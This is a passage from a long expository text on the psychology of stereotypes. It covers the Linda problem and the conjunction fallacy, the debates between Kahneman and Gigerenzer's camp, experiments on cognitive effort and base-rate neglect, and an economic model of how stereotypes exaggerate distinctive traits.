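They also asked about Hollywood actresses. In the first group, 65% thought that having divorced more than four times was more representative of an actress than voting Democratic. In the second group, 83% thought that more actresses voted Democratic than had divorced more than four times. Tversky and Kahneman explained that an attribute is representative of a class if it is "very diagnostic", meaning that its relative frequency is "much higher in that class than in a relevant reference class".

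Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of actresses have divorced more than four times, compared with 0.5% of other women, and that 70% of actresses vote Democratic, compared with 50% of other women. Far more actresses vote Democratic than have divorced that often, but repeated divorce is ten times as common among actresses as among other women, while voting Democratic is only 1.4 times as common. Economists later built a formal model of stereotypes on this clause about diagnostic attributes, measuring representativeness by the ratio of the two shares.

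Most students who compared the frequencies gave what was presumably the right answer. The example therefore shows that a trait can be representative without people thinking it common, but not that people mistake representativeness for frequency. To show this mistake, Tversky and Kahneman needed a probability question with an answer that was wrong whatever the facts were, so they used the conjunction rule.

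### Linda and Bill

Tversky and Kahneman wrote sketches of two imaginary people. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Bill is 34, intelligent but unimaginative and rather lifeless. At school he was good at mathematics but poor at the humanities.

Eight statements followed each sketch. Linda's included that she was a bank teller, that she was active in the feminist movement, and that she was both. Bill's included that he was an accountant, that he played jazz for a hobby, and that both were true. When 88 undergraduates ranked the statements by resemblance, 85% thought Linda most like a feminist, less like a feminist bank teller and least like a bank teller. Similarly, 87% thought Bill most like an accountant, less like an accountant who played jazz and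 least like someone who played jazz. These orders are reasonable for resemblance but would be a mistake in a ranking by probability.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this in three ways. In indirect tests, one group judged the combination and another judged its parts, so nobody could compare them. In subtle tests, the same people ranked all eight statements, with the important ones scattered among the others. In transparent tests, the wording or layout made the comparison hard to miss. These are the shares of people who broke the rule in the subtle test:

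| Training | Bill | Linda |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates with no statistics | 92% | 89% |
| Graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course | 86% | 90% |
| Doctoral students in decision science with several advanced courses | 83% | 85% |

Tversky and Kahneman had expected even the untrained students to notice that some statements contained others. But people ranked them much the same way in the subtle test as in the indirect one. Average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated at .98 for Linda and .96 for Bill.

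They then tried to make the rule as obvious as they could, in a series of tests with different participants:

| Transparent version of the Linda problem | Participants | Share who broke the rule or rejected the argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Choose the better of two arguments | 58 | 65% |
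| Rate each, with "bank teller" changed to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which to bet on, for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each, after several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

The third version presented two arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and the other that Linda resembled a feminist more than a bank teller. Most people preferred the argument from resemblance. Statistical training reduced the error, but only when the comparison was clear. In interviews, untrained participants usually said they had noticed that one statement contained the other but had not seen why that should settle the question. After accepting the rule, one of them said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

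The sketch of Linda seems to cause the error, because almost everyone obeyed the rule when she was described only as "a 31-year-old woman". Expert knowledge did not prevent similar errors. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories and lists of symptoms to rank by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom above the untypical symptom alone.

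The error was much easier to correct in another problem. People estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one.

| Form of the question | Share who gave the combination the higher figure |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
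| Numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that counting individuals helps people see one set as part of another. Their critics accepted that counts reduce the error, but explained the reduction differently.

### What the question seemed to ask

Many critics think the participants sensibly answered a question the experimenters had not meant to ask. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. Nobody needs the sketch of Linda to see that a part can't be more probable than the whole, so participants who assume the sketch is relevant will look for an interpretation of the question that makes it relevant.

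One such interpretation is that "bank teller" means "bank teller who is not a feminist". Choosing the feminist bank teller then breaks no rule, because the two groups don't overlap. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed several experiments in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999) and concluded that 20% to 50% of participants understood it this way. In an experiment by Dulany and Hilton, 32 of 61 people appeared to break the rule, but only half of those 32 had taken "bank teller" to leave open whether Linda was a feminist.

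This can explain part of the error, which is less common when the wording rules the interpretation out. But 57% of participants still broke the rule when the statement contained "whether or not". The interpretation is also much less likely in the indirect tests, where people who judged "bank teller" never saw the combination.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute the violations to the word "probability", which in everyday language can mean that something is plausible or makes a credible story. They gave 18 students in Munich the Linda problem in German, and 15 broke the rule. They then asked them to explain the word to an imaginary person who did not speak German well. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. Another 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each statement. None of them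 broke the rule, and 54 of their 55 explanations of "frequency" were mathematical.

To find out whether the word or the set of women made the difference, Hertwig and Gigerenzer changed them separately:

| Version | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Description of 200 women; estimate how many are bank tellers | 13% |
| Description of Linda; imagine 200 women like her and estimate how many | 20% |
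| Description of Linda; imagine women like her, number not given, and estimate how many | 16% |
| Description of 200 women, from whom Linda is drawn at random; estimate the probability | 67% |

These results count against Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that stating the number of individuals explains the improvement. People still did well on frequency questions without that number, and most still broke the rule on probability questions with it. However, part of the usual advantage of frequency questions comes from the type of answer requested rather than the word "frequency". People break the rule less often when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer put this difference at about 30 percentage points.

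In another experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer first asked participants how good an example of each category Linda was. In the probability question that followed, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who had not answered the earlier question. Among people who thought aloud, the share fell from 82% to 27%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that people who have just judged resemblance assume that the next question is about something else.

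The students' explanations of "probability" are weaker evidence. The students gave these explanations after ranking the statements, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than how they had first understood the word. The most common explanation was "possibility", which does not excuse the error, because if Linda could be a feminist bank teller, she could be a bank teller. "Plausibility" is a better excuse. But someone who judges a story's plausibility when asked for its probability is doing much what Tversky and Kahneman said people do. Kahneman later called this process attribute substitution in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*.

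Tversky and Kahneman also used a bet, which let them avoid the word "probability". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, rolled 20 times, and offered students $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so the shorter one wins whenever the longer one does. Starting from any particular roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of 2 in 243, or 0.8%. The longer one needs an extra green, which has a probability of two thirds, so its probability is 0.5%. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, which has a more typical share of greens.

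Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that some students may have thought that only the number of each colour mattered. Five rolls have a 4.1% chance of giving one green and four reds, while six rolls have an 8.2% chance of giving two greens and four reds, so the longer sequence would be the better choice. This explanation is possible, but it relies on a different misunderstanding from the one they propose for Linda.

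### Whether the rule applies to one person

Gigerenzer also denied that breaking the rule was an error. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he pointed out that many statisticians are frequentists, who use "probability" only for how often something happens in a long series of cases. For a frequentist, the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller has no meaning, so no answer about Linda can violate probability theory.

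Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that the conjunction rule is essentially a matter of logic. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, she must be a bank teller, so people can see which is more likely without estimating either probability. They added that any particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and that most people would think it a mistake to deny this.

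In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), Gigerenzer answered that sensible people might well say a dying patient is more likely to die within a week, because they take the alternative to mean the rest of the year. He objected to "content-blind" norms, which psychologists apply without considering what a problem is about. His example shows that a question's meaning depends on its context. But a week and the rest of the year don't overlap, so the answer he defends does not break the conjunction rule.

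The philosopher Peter Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, found that the two sides had partly misunderstood each other. Gigerenzer's complaint was that psychologists had assumed there were norms for single cases without defending them. He told Vranas that he did not mean to claim that frequentism was true. Vranas therefore defended such norms. A person can be more or less confident that Linda is a bank teller, whether or not anyone calls this confidence a probability, and there are long-standing arguments that such confidence should follow the rules of probability.

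One of them is the Dutch book argument, which shows that people who break the rules would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Suppose someone thinks $4 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and $2 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if she is a bank teller. A bookmaker sells this person the first ticket for $4 and buys the second from them for $2, which leaves them $2 down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two payouts cancel out. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, the person owes another $10. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. The person loses at least $2 in every case.

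Gigerenzer objected that Vranas had not shown why such arguments apply to the Linda problem. Vranas answered that they apply to any subject. That seems right for anyone whose answer expresses how confident they are, and 56% of Tversky and Kahneman's students did prefer the worse bet. But the arguments don't count against someone who meant only that the feminist bank teller makes a better story.

Gigerenzer also complained that "representativeness" is too vague to explain anything. Psychologists can use it to explain why people neglect base rates, and use some other heuristic to explain why people rely on them too much. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness with separate rankings, as in the Tom W. experiment. This makes the theory testable for any given problem, but it does not predict which traits people will find representative of a group. The clause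 about diagnostic attributes comes closer to predicting this.

### Opponents run an experiment together

If frequency questions help only because people can compare the two sets, they should not help people who see only one set. Kahneman and Tversky tested this in 1996 by asking Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted various descriptions. Of the 36 students who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Among students who estimated only one of these numbers, the median answer was "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for bank tellers and active feminists.

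Gigerenzer did not count this as an inconsistency, since no individual had given contradictory answers. Kahneman and Tversky compared it to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another although no patient takes both.

Ralph Hertwig objected more specifically that "bank tellers and active feminists" can refer to everyone who is either, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues and colleagues who are not friends. In Munich in 1997, students estimated on average that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

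Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to settle the matter with joint experiments. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda belonged to each category. Each participant estimated only one of these categories, either alone or with unrelated ones such as high school teachers.

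| Category | With one unrelated category | Alone | With five unrelated categories, after ranking them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "Bank tellers who are feminists" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Hertwig had expected the error to disappear with the wording "and are", which is hard to read as "either", while Kahneman had expected it to remain. The error remained when participants also judged other categories, but disappeared when they did not. Neither researcher had foreseen that the other categories would matter.

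Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that people compare categories when they judge several of them, but disagreed about the effect. Kahneman thought that comparison makes people think of a typical member of each category, whereas people judging a single category have time to notice what the words imply. Hertwig pointed out that the five unrelated categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the estimate for "and are". A researcher could therefore make the error appear or disappear by choosing the categories. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people do not always rely on representativeness.

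The three also tested a sketch of James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists, with the categories "artists" and "Republicans". The error appeared for James in the third experiment but not in the first. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison of "and" with "and are" among 1,032 people. They again found the error for Linda but not for James, and no sign that the ambiguity of "and" caused it. The Linda result is therefore solid, but it does not apply to every description that fits a stereotype.

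### Support instead of probability

Other researchers think that people judge how strongly the sketch supports each statement, not how probable the statement is. Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori proposed this in 2008. In their terms, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises its probability, however low that probability remains. Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Out of 1,000 women | Out of 1,000 women like Linda |
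|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 20 | 10 |
| Feminist bank tellers | 2 | 8 |

The sketch halves the probability that Linda is a bank teller and quadruples the probability that she is a feminist bank teller. It is therefore evidence against the first statement and for the second, although the second is still less probable than the first.

Tversky and Kahneman considered a related idea in 1983, that people judge how probable the sketch would be if each statement were true, but replied that this could not explain an error about tennis. They had asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg would reach the 1981 Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Here it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that Borg reaches the final, given the result of that final. The reply works less well against Crupi and colleagues, because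 Borg's record does support the prediction that he would win.

Tentori, Crupi and Selena Russo tested the proposal in 2013 by separating support from probability. They described someone with a degree in violin performance and asked, for instance, whether this person was more likely to be an expert mountaineer or an expert mountaineer who also gave music lessons. A comparison question replaced the music lessons with owning an umbrella. Owning an umbrella is more probable than giving music lessons, but the degree does not support it. People made the error more often with the music lessons.

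The result fits the Hollywood actress example. Voting Democratic, like the umbrella, is common but not distinctive, while repeated divorce is distinctive, like the music lessons. Crupi and colleagues' explanation is therefore more a refinement of the clause about diagnostic attributes than a rival to it, although it allows for the possibility that people judge support quite accurately and go wrong only when they report it as probability.

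### What an added detail does to a stereotype

The Linda experiments show that a stereotype can make a narrower claim about someone more convincing than a broader one that includes it. They don't show that people who meet a bank teller will expect whatever trait best distinguishes bank tellers, because people in the Linda problem reason from a description to a group, and the detail that improves the fit is also a group membership.

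Tversky and Kahneman found the same with accusations. They described a policeman as prone to violence, and people thought it more likely that he was involved in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect than that he was involved in the heroin trade. The assault had nothing to do with the drugs, but it fitted their picture of him. In another problem, people ranked the possible findings of an investigation into a meek businessman with a conviction for smuggling. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although he could also have killed him for other reasons.

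Each added detail makes a claim true in fewer cases. If 10 of 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers and 8 of those are feminists, perhaps 6 of the 8 go to demonstrations and 4 of the 6 live alone. The full description of Linda is vivid and consistent, but it is less than half as likely to be true as the statement that she is a bank teller.

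## Whether stereotypes save effort: experiments from 1990 onwards

In 1984 the psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor described people as "cognitive misers", who take shortcuts because they can process only a limited amount of information. If stereotypes are such shortcuts, people should rely on them more when careful thought is difficult, and relying on them should leave more capacity for other things. The experiments with Tom W. and Linda did not test either prediction, because Tversky and Kahneman did not vary how hard it was for participants to think.

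### Morning people and evening people

Some people are most alert early in the day and others late. Galen Bodenhausen used this difference to test the first prediction in *Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics* (1990). In one study, participants judged the probability that people had various characteristics, in problems like Linda's. In the other, participants judged whether students accused of misbehaviour, such as an athlete accused of cheating, were guilty. Morning people relied on stereotypes much more in the evening, and evening people much more in the morning. Neither the hour alone nor a general difference between early and late risers can explain this reversal.

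*For Whom (and When) the Time Bell Tolls* (May, Hasher and Healey, 2023) describes an experiment on persuasion with a similar result. When older adults read an advertisement for a pain reliever, strong arguments persuaded them at their best time of day, and attractive pictures had more influence at their worst. But the time of day matters less for people without a strong preference for mornings or evenings. They made up 62% of 23,725 students at Michigan State University, so Bodenhausen's result may not apply to most students.

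Later tests have been less favourable. *Prime Time?* (McClelland, 2016) tested 59 students at two times of day, but its method for bringing a stereotype to mind failed, so the result was inconclusive. *An Examination of Circadian Impacts on Judgments* (Dickinson, Smith and McClelland, 2019) randomly assigned people to judge criminal suspects either between 2 and 4 in the afternoon or between 3 and 5 in the morning. In the first study, 120 people kept to their assigned times. The night group was much sleepier than the afternoon group (an average of 6.4 against 3.4 on a nine-point scale), but its ratings of guilt were no higher. The time of day also did not affect how much attention people paid to the strength of the evidence. These results count against the idea that tired people judge carelessly in general, but they are a weaker test of stereotyping because the study did not compare suspects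 from different social groups.

Dickinson and colleagues also cite experiments in which people short of sleep gave new evidence less weight relative to the base rate in an abstract probability task. This fits Bodenhausen's study of misbehaviour, where the stereotype was the base rate and the facts of the case were the new evidence. In a problem like Tom W.'s, however, the stereotype comes in through the sketch, which is the new evidence, so the same tendency would make tired people rely on the stereotype less.

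In *Implicit Associations Have a Circadian Rhythm* (2014), Jonathan Zadra and Dennis Proffitt reported that bias on four versions of the Implicit Association Test rose and fell over 24 hours, peaking at about nine in the evening. But people chose when to take the test, and those who took it late at night may have differed from those who took it at noon. A 2016 reply, *Time-of-day effects in implicit racial in-group preferences are likely selection effects*, used about 1.2 million results to test this possibility. If the body clock caused the rhythm, its timing should have shifted during daylight saving time, but it did not.

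### A stereotype has to come to mind first

Daniel Gilbert and Gregory Hixon pointed out in 1991 that being busy might also prevent stereotyping, because people have to think of a stereotype before they can use it. Psychologists call these two steps activation and application, and Gilbert and Hixon tested them separately.

In the first experiment, participants watched a video of a woman holding up cards with incomplete words and filled in the missing letters. Some of the words could be completed to fit stereotypes of Asian people, such as S_Y ("shy") or POLI_E ("polite"). Half of the participants had to keep an eight-digit number in mind during the task. Those with no number to remember gave more of the stereotypical words when the woman was Asian than when she was white. Those rehearsing the number did not, even though they could see her just as well.

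In the second experiment, participants then heard the woman describe her day and rated her character. Some were busy while they completed the words, some while they listened, some at both stages, and some at neither. The most stereotyped ratings came from people who were busy only while they listened. Being busy therefore kept the stereotype from coming to mind, but made people rely on it more once it had.

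In 1998, Steven Spencer and colleagues found that busy participants again failed to activate the stereotype under ordinary conditions, but did activate it if they had just been told that they had done badly on an intelligence test. The researchers proposed that looking down on someone else helps people restore their opinion of themselves. This is close to Lippmann's idea of the stereotype as a guarantee of self-respect, and it means that saving effort is at most part of the reason stereotypes come to mind.

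### Whether a label frees capacity

*Stereotypes as energy-saving devices* (Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen, 1994) tested the second prediction by giving people two tasks at once. In the first study, 24 students read lists of personality traits describing four men and tried to form an impression of each while listening to a recording about Indonesia's geography and economy. Half of the students also saw a label for each man, such as "doctor" or "skinhead", which fitted some of his traits and was unrelated to the rest. Afterwards, they all recalled the traits and took a quiz on Indonesia.

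| Average score | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled traits that fitted the label | 4.42 | 2.08 |
| Recalled traits unrelated to the label | 1.83 | 1.33 |
| Correct answers about Indonesia | 8.75 | 6.66 |

The first row is weak evidence of saved effort, because someone who remembers the label "skinhead" can guess some of the traits. The quiz is better evidence, since the label gives no clue about Indonesia. Macrae and colleagues concluded that the labels had made the first task easier and left more attention for the recording. In a second study they showed the labels too briefly for participants to notice consciously and found the same benefit, so a stereotype seems to save effort even when people don't use it on purpose. In a third study they replaced the quiz with a measure of how participants reacted to a signal while forming impressions, and again found that the labels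 saved mental capacity.

The first study had only 12 people in each group, so it could give only a rough estimate of the benefit. Henesy repeated it with similar materials in an undergraduate thesis, *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?* (2021), and found no benefit. The claim that stereotypes free capacity now has less support than its place in textbooks suggests, though one failed replication does not cancel three positive studies, especially as two of them used different methods from the first.

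If a stereotype does save effort, people may use that effort to learn about the same person rather than on an unrelated task. Jeffrey Sherman and colleagues reported in 1998 that busy people who knew someone's group attended more to behaviour that contradicted the stereotype than to behaviour that fitted it. On this account, a stereotype lets people skim what they already expect, which can help them learn something new about the person. People who were simply minimising effort would ignore the surprising details.

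People who read about a kind act usually infer at once, without trying to, that the person is kind. Mangels and Degner (2023), in *When the punk wishes you a great day, he still appears friendly*, ran four experiments with 1,004 participants and found that stereotypes did not reliably make this inference less likely when the person belonged to a group with the opposite reputation. Earlier experiments had suggested that they did, and other researchers had thought that stereotypes work even faster, by stopping people from drawing conclusions that don't fit.

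### From the category to the person

Even if stereotypes save effort, people sometimes think it worthwhile to make the effort to judge someone as an individual. In 1990, Fiske and Steven Neuberg described when this happens. In their continuum model, impressions range from those based entirely on a person's category to those built from individual details, and people begin at the category end.

Suppose an observer meets a librarian. The observer first places the person in that category, more or less automatically. If the person is of no interest, the process stops there and the observer's impression is simply the stereotype. Otherwise the observer checks whether further details fit the category, and keeps it if they do. If they don't, the observer looks for a better category, perhaps a narrower one such as "librarian who runs the local theatre". The observer puts the impression together detail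 by detail only when no category fits, and this step takes the most time and attention.

People move along the continuum when they meet information that is hard to reconcile with the category, or when they are motivated, mainly because motivation makes them pay more attention to details. Neuberg and Fiske had tested the effect of motivation in 1987 by telling students that they would work with a man who had recently left hospital after treatment for schizophrenia. Some students could win a prize for what the pair achieved together, while others could win only for their own work. Those who depended on their partner spent longer on the information about him, and it had more influence on how much they liked him. Having to justify a judgement to someone else, or wanting to be accurate, can have a similar effect.

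Paying attention to individual details does not guarantee accuracy, because a motivated observer may also read them as confirming the stereotype. In Kunda and Thagard's network model, individual details can also outweigh the stereotype, but without extra effort. Fiske and Taylor later replaced the "cognitive miser" with a "motivated tactician", who chooses between shortcuts and careful thought according to the situation. This account is more realistic but harder to test, because either choice can fit it unless researchers measure the person's motives separately.

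### An easy question in place of a hard one

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that many shortcuts work by attribute substitution. Someone who has to judge a hard-to-assess attribute judges another that comes to mind more easily, and gives the result as the answer to the original question. They may not notice that they have changed the question. With Linda, the hard attribute is the probability that she is a bank teller, and the easy one is how much she resembles a bank teller.

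Substitution happens only when a person cannot readily answer the hard question, can readily answer a related one, and does not catch the mistake. A question about resemblance is a good candidate for the related one because, as Kahneman explains, people register similarity automatically, much as they register size or loudness. Just mentioning a social category also makes the traits in its stereotype come to mind more easily for a while.

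The third condition depends on a distinction between two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow and deliberate and can follow rules. On this account, System 1 judges by resemblance, and System 2 could correct the judgment but usually doesn't. Frederick illustrated this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the correct answer is 5 cents. The puzzle was answered wrongly by 50% of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 University of Michigan students, although any of them could have checked the sum.

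Frederick later built the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test made up of puzzles of this kind. Blanchar and Sparkman used it in the two studies reported in *Individual Differences In Miserly Thinking Predict Endorsement Of Racial/Ethnic Stereotypes*. People who gave the quick wrong answers agreed more with racial and ethnic stereotypes, even after allowing for their general cognitive ability and their motivation to think things through. This supports the miser hypothesis, but agreeing with a stereotype is not the same as applying it to a stranger, and a correlation can't show that quick thinking led people to hold the belief.

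Gilbert and Hixon's results are hard to assign to just one of the two systems. Kahneman regards interference from a second task as the most useful sign that a process belongs to System 2. By that standard, thinking of the stereotype depended partly on System 2 in Gilbert and Hixon's experiment, since rehearsing a number prevented it. A written problem that names the group or describes a familiar type may remove the step of thinking of the stereotype, which would make stereotypes look more automatic in such problems than they are when people meet.

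### One doctor in a thousand people

If people think of the stereotype first and the base rate only after reflection, those who give the stereotypical answer should not notice anything wrong. Wim De Neys and Tamara Glumicic tested this in 2008 with a more extreme form of the engineer and lawyer problem. One example described a study of 997 nurses and 3 doctors. Paul, a participant chosen at random, is 34, lives in a beautiful house in a smart suburb, speaks well, follows politics and puts a lot of time into his career.

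Most people say that Paul is probably a doctor. They would be right only if the description were more than 332 times as likely to be true of a doctor as of a nurse. If it were ten times as likely, the odds that he is a doctor would be 30 to 997, or about a 3% chance.

De Neys and Glumicic gave people some problems in which the description and the base rate conflicted and others in which they agreed, for instance when the description fitted a doctor and 997 of the people in the sample were doctors. People took longer over the conflicting problems and remembered their base rates better afterwards. In a later experiment by De Neys and two colleagues, people were also less confident in their answers to conflicting problems. Obrecht and Chesney (2016), in *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, point out that a conflict could affect people who gave the stereotypical answer only if they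 had some intuition about the base rate or had stopped to think about it.

In 2009, Franssens and De Neys tested whether it takes effort to notice that a stereotype conflicts with a base rate. They asked people to remember a pattern of dots while solving problems. This extra load made people choose the base-rate answer less often, but they still remembered the base rates from problems where the two conflicted. Noticing the conflict therefore seems to take little effort, while acting on it takes more.

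This may be true only when the base rates are extreme. Gordon Pennycook, Jonathan Fugelsang and Derek Koehler varied the base rates over five experiments in 2012, and people who gave the stereotypical answer slowed down only when the rates were extreme. Almost anyone can see that base rates of 997 to 3 conflict with the stereotype, but Kahneman and Tversky's participants were given 70 to 30 and may not have noticed a conflict.

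Sixty-two volunteers at the University of Saskatchewan answered problems like Paul's twice, once with the first answer that came to mind and once after thinking for as long as they wanted. Base rates affected even the first answers. When the description and the base rate conflicted, people rarely combined them. Most rated the answer suggested by the base rate as either more than 90% or less than 10% likely, and three quarters of the participants gave at least one answer on each side of the scale. The moderate neglect of base rates seen on average may therefore be a mixture of nearly complete neglect and nearly complete reliance.

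The extra time did not bring the volunteers closer to the base rate either. When they changed an answer to a problem in which the stereotype and the base rate conflicted, they moved away from the base rate nearly as often as towards it. They could take up to 12 seconds to give a first answer, long enough for some reflection, but in 2017 Bence Bago and De Neys used a much shorter limit and added a memory task. Most people who ended with the base-rate answer had already given it as their first answer under this pressure. Some people evidently reach the base rate quickly, and others use their thinking time to find reasons for the answer that fits the stereotype.

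### Arguments from Sal and Sam

More time may fail to help because people don't use it to consider the base rate. Obrecht and Chesney gave 438 students 12 problems like Paul's, and in half of the problems the description conflicted with the base rate. Before answering, some students rated one of two arguments, some rated both and some rated neither. "Sal" argued that Paul was probably a nurse because 997 of the 1,000 people were nurses, and "Sam" argued that he was probably a doctor because of the description. The students answered on a scale from 1, very confident in the stereotypical answer, to 6, very confident in the base-rate answer.

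These are the average answers to the conflicting problems, with students divided by their score on a test of numerical ability:

| Arguments rated | Lower numerical ability | Higher numerical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.15 | 2.76 |
| Base rate only | 2.85 | 2.68 |
| Stereotype only | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Both | 2.91 | 3.19 |

Students with lower numerical ability moved their answers towards the base rate whichever argument they rated, while the others did so only after rating both. Explaining why the information mattered made the arguments seem stronger but did not significantly change the answers. Obrecht and Chesney conclude that people often neglect base rates because they don't stop to think, rather than because they have considered them and found them less informative.

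Sam's argument had the most surprising effect, since drawing attention to the stereotype might have been expected to strengthen its influence. But the argument also made students less confident when the base rate and the stereotype agreed, lowering their average from 4.79 to 4.59, so it moved answers towards the middle of the scale in both kinds of problem. Students may have become less sure after weighing someone else's argument, without giving the base rate any more thought. This explanation works less well for Sal's argument, which moved answers towards the base rate when it conflicted with the stereotype and had no significant effect when the two agreed.

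Every average in the table is still below 3.5, the middle of the scale, so even students who had rated both arguments leaned towards the stereotype. Students who gave stereotypical answers to the conflicting problems also gave Sam's argument better ratings than Sal's. They had considered the base rate at least long enough to rate an argument for it, but found the description more convincing.

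## A formal model of how stereotypes exaggerate: 2010 to 2016

Saving effort may explain why people keep only a few facts about each group in mind, but it is less clear why they keep the group's distinctive traits rather than its most common ones, which would usually give better predictions. A group of economists proposed that distinctive traits are easier to recall. They turned Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 remark about diagnostic attributes into a formula for calculating how far a stereotype should depart from the facts.

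### A hot dog and a glass of milk

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010), in *What Comes to Mind*, describe a "local thinker", who has all the relevant facts in memory but recalls only some of them when making a judgement. Their main example is about Senator George McGovern, who was courting Jewish voters in New York in 1972. At a hot dog stand he asked for "Kosher and a glass of milk", evidently unaware that a kosher meal can't combine meat and milk. A voter who hears about this has to decide whether McGovern is qualified for office. These are Gennaioli and Shleifer's invented figures for candidates who make such a mistake:

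| | Familiar with Jewish concerns | Unfamiliar with them |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 2.4% | 43% |
| Unqualified | 2.6% | 52% |

Someone who used the whole table would put the chance that McGovern was qualified at about 45%. Most candidates don't know the dietary rules, so his mistake is weak evidence about whether he was qualified. But candidates familiar with the rules are slightly more likely to be qualified than those who aren't (48% against 45%), so the local thinker pictures a qualified candidate as familiar and an unqualified one as unfamiliar. The local thinker then compares the 2.4% who are qualified and familiar with the 52% who are unqualified and unfamiliar, forgets the 43% who are qualified but unfamiliar, and concludes that McGovern has only a 4% chance of being qualified.

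The shortcut produces a much smaller error when the mental pictures fit most people. In a second example, where nearly all qualified candidates are familiar and nearly all unqualified ones are not, the local thinker answers 16%, and the correct answer is 17.5%.

The model gives a similar explanation of the Linda problem. Suppose two thirds of the former student activists who work as bank tellers are feminists. Feminists are even more common among former activists in other jobs, such as social work, so "bank teller" brings to mind a bank teller who is not a feminist. Only a third of these tellers fit that picture, so "bank teller" seems half as likely as "feminist bank teller". Hertwig and Gigerenzer had also argued that many people take "bank teller" to exclude feminists, but they thought people inferred this from the wording. Gennaioli and Shleifer attribute it to memory, and the participants'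 answers alone can't show which explanation is right. Gennaioli and Shleifer add that their model does not directly account for the cab problem.

### The formula

The 2010 model deals with the probability that a person belongs to a group. Bordalo and colleagues, who include Gennaioli and Shleifer, turned the question round and asked what people expect of someone whose group they already know. They use "type" for any one value that a trait can take, such as red hair, and define how representative type t is of group G as a likelihood ratio:

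R(t) = P(t | G) ÷ P(t | comparison group)

People recall types with a high R more easily and so give them too much weight. In the most convenient version of the model, the share of the group that people believe to be of type t is:

believed share of t = P(t | G) × R(t)^θ ÷ the sum of P(s | G) × R(s)^θ over all types s

The number θ (theta) determines how strongly representativeness distorts belief. If θ is 0, people's beliefs match the true shares. The division makes the believed shares add up to 100%.

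Take the Irish, 10% of whom have red hair, and assume that the figure for the comparison group is 1%.

| | Red hair | Other hair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Irish | 10% | 90% |
| Share of the comparison group | 1% | 99% |
| R | 10 | 0.91 |
| Share of the Irish × R | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Believed share when θ is 1 | 55% | 45% |

With θ at 0.5, the formula uses the square roots of 10 and 0.91 instead of the ratios, and the believed share of redheads is 27%. The believed share also depends on the true frequency. If only 1% of the Irish had red hair and 0.1% of the comparison group did, R would again be 10, but the believed share at θ = 1 would be about 9%.

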